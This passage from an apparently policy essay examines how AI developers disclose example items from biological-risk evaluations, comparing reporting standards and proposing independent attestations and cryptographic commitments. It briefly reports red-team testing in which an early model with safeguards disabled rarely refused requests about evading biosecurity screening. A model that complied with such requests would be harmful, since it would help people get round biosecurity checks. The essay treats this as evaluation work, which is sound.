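| Frontier Model Forum | One question from the test set | The public | Allowed for hazardous details | No statement required |
| STREAM | One item and answer for each evaluation | The public | Allowed if the item's complexity stays visible | Statement required for full credit |
| EU Code, Measure 7.3 | At least five inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | The AI Office | Only if national security law requires it | Random selection |
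| EU Code, Measure 10.2 | None | The public | Allowed to protect safeguards and commercial information | No statement required |
| California SB 53 | None | The public | Allowed on listed grounds, with an explanation | No statement required |

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues compared three model reports against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

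For most evaluations, two of the three researchers graded the report independently and noted the passages that supported each grade. Only one researcher did the first round for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. They sent the grades to the companies for objections before finalising them.

The paper found no example question in any of the reports. It numbers the relevant criterion as 1.i, 1.ii and 1.iii in different places, but STREAM's own number is 1(iii).

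| Report | Chemical and biological tests | Example items | STREAM criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions; open-ended ProtocolQA; tacit knowledge and troubleshooting; single-select virology test | None | 8 of 22 for the long-form questions; 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA |
| Claude 4 | Virology Capabilities Test; part of LAB-Bench; long-form virology tasks; bioweapons knowledge questions; creative biology; short computational biology tasks | None | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
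| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-select virology test; part of LAB-Bench; WMDP | None | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

All three researchers had also helped to write STREAM, so they were not independent judges of how reasonable its demands are. They found that grading unavoidably involved some subjective judgement, although STREAM was designed to minimise it. But judgement matters much less for this criterion than for most, because graders only have to check whether a report contains a test question.

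Short reports don't fully explain the missing examples, because at least one report met at least the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted. No report met even the minimum for the other seven, which included giving an example task, fully detailing how testers got the best performance from the model, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

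Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought examples were important, or may have worried about security and contamination. Those worries could explain why Google DeepMind gave no example from Deloitte's private questions on biological weapons, but not why it gave none from WMDP, whose questions Li and colleagues had screened for hazards and published a year earlier. Google DeepMind could have reprinted a WMDP question without revealing anything new, so the omission looks more like habit or a lack of demand from readers than a security decision.

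### What 2026 reports disclose about their tests

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that three reports from one spring may not represent current practice. They had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and some of OpenAI's more recent documents fit this.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight evaluations under its biological and chemical heading. Two of the titles, "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" and "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", include the answer format, which readers need to interpret the scores. Another title, "Biorisk knowledge", is about as vague as the name of Deloitte's test.

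*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three newer biology tests. In Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, it develops new prediction methods in computational biology. In a test by Sequitur Research, it does simulated laboratory work.

| Evaluation | Technique | What the description tells readers | What an example could add |
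|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Structural description | The model sees the experimental context and a hypothesis, then estimates a probability; the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics | How strongly the context hints at the result |
| EUREKA-Bench | Structural description | Tasks cover five areas, from enzyme function to interactions between viruses and bacteria; accuracy and novelty get separate grades | What graders count as novel |
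| Sequitur Research's lab automation test | Substitution and structural description | The model modifies the DNA of three "benign proxy organisms" and designs a two-tiered check of its initial findings | How closely the work resembles work on a dangerous organism |

A system card may describe a test in one part and give an example in another, so these passages aren't enough to tell whether the 2025 finding still holds for OpenAI, let alone for Anthropic or Google. They are evidence, though, that a developer can disclose a good deal about a test's form in two or three sentences.

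Retired Bio-Probe questions could also serve as examples. The academics who own its 21 results haven't published them, so models can't have memorised them. Once they publish a result, later models may learn it and OpenAI would have to retire that question anyway. OpenAI could then print the question in full, with the model's original estimate and the outcome. If the experiment was harmless, this would disclose nothing dangerous.

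For the Sequitur test, whether an example is representative depends on how closely its organism matches the ones the testers were worried about. A common laboratory organism, with decades of published protocols, could make the work much easier. A virologist or microbiologist who knew which organisms were of concern could tell the public whether the match was close without naming those organisms.

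### Vouching for items that nobody can print

Some items may be too dangerous to publish even with redactions. For these, McCaslin and colleagues accept an attestation, a statement from an independent party, such as a government AI institute, that has seen the withheld material. The developer must confirm in the model report that it gave the party this specific material, and must include the party's statement. Reed and colleagues applied the same rule when they graded the three reports, so a developer that shows its items to a government institute but publishes no statement from it gets no credit.

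An attestation such as "We have reviewed the test items" can be true but almost useless, because it proves only that the items exist. Readers need the attester to tell them roughly what a good example would have shown: how hard the items are, how closely they match a real threat, and whether the answer keys are right. They also need to know how much the attester checked and who paid for the work.

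Suppose the brewing test had to stay secret and the developer had printed only the cider item. Two outside brewers could write:

> The developer paid us a fixed fee and could not edit this statement. We read all 48 items and their answer keys. We drew 20 at random and solved them before looking at the keys, and we think two of the keys are wrong. The printed item about cider replaces one about beer. It keeps the step that makes the original hard, but a solver can earn one point on it with faulty reasoning that would earn nothing on the original. In our judgement, 31 of the 48 items describe problems a beginner would meet when trying to rescue a batch. We did not test any model or check the reported scores.

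This invented statement reveals nothing about refractometers but answers most of the questions a careful reader would have. If the two brewers are right about both keys, the whole test has between 2 and 12 wrong keys, with 95% confidence. Solving the items before seeing the keys matters because a wrong answer can look convincing to someone who hasn't attempted the question. The last sentence stops readers from assuming that the brewers also endorsed the developer's conclusions.

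Developers already give outsiders access that is at least as sensitive. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI let SecureBio test several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

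The published summary covers the model's behaviour on SecureBio's own tests, so it isn't an attestation about OpenAI's tests. But an organisation that can be trusted with an unprotected model can presumably also be trusted with a few dozen test questions. One expert spending half an hour on each of 48 questions would need 24 hours of work, which could fit into a two-and-a-half-week testing period.

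Attestation requires readers to trust the attester instead of the developer, and the attester may hope for more work from the same company. If the developer can also block an unfavourable statement, readers will see only the favourable ones. The European Commission's Measure 7.4 addresses a related problem by requiring signatories to include available reports from their external evaluators in the model report, while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings.

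### Proving that an item hasn't changed

A reader might also suspect that a developer wrote its example, or adjusted the answer key, after seeing the model's results. The developer can settle this without publishing the item by using a cryptographic commitment. Before testing, it puts the item, its answer key and its rubric into a file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's hash. Later, it gives the file to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the file has changed at all, the hashes will almost certainly differ.

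The random string has to stay secret from the public. Suppose the developer printed the brewing item with "refractometer" blacked out, beside a hash of the complete item with no random string. Anyone could undo the redaction by filling the gap with "thermometer", "hydrometer" and "refractometer", hashing each version and seeing which hash matched. The same attack would work on the name of a pathogen, because there are few enough names to try them all.

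Separate commitments can also show that a developer didn't pick its example by hand. The developer could publish 48 numbered hashes, one for each item, and let the auditor choose a number at random. If the auditor chose 17, the developer would have to produce item 17, and the auditor could confirm that the printed version was a fair redaction of it. The developer would also have to declare in advance that these 48 items were the whole test, because otherwise it could prepare several sets and mention only the one it liked best.

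None of this shows that an item is good. The cider question with the wrong answer key would produce just as valid a hash as the corrected version. A commitment also doesn't prove that the model took the test or that the developer reported its score accurately.

Bricman uses hashes for a different purpose, publishing questions with hashed answers so that anyone can run the test. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers, then tries to answer the other experts' questions and hashes those answers too. To check quality, an auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and for which their hashes match. The auditor can tell that the experts agree without seeing their answers, but the experts could all be wrong in the same way.

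The brewing item shows how the scheme's requirements that answers be exact and hard to guess can conflict. Two competent brewers who answered 1.012 and 1.013 would appear to disagree, although the rubric accepts both. Asking for two decimal places would solve that but leave only about six plausible answers, from 1.00 to 1.05, which an attacker could try in minutes. A language model could shorten the search by ranking the guesses, as Bricman points out.

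The scheme also relies on developers to report their scores honestly, since a company could falsely claim that its model did badly on the test. Bricman suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, might eventually solve this problem. They would have to show that a particular model had answered the test questions and earned the reported score. He wrote in 2023 that the necessary tools were at an early stage.

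Publishing questions with hidden answers can also draw attention to the questions. Bricman considers adding many less sensitive questions as decoys, so that attackers waste effort on them. But if only 10% of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90% without answering any of those correctly. An example drawn at random from such a test would also have a 90% chance of being a decoy, which could mislead readers about the dangerous questions. An attester could correct this by stating what share of the questions were decoys, without identifying them.
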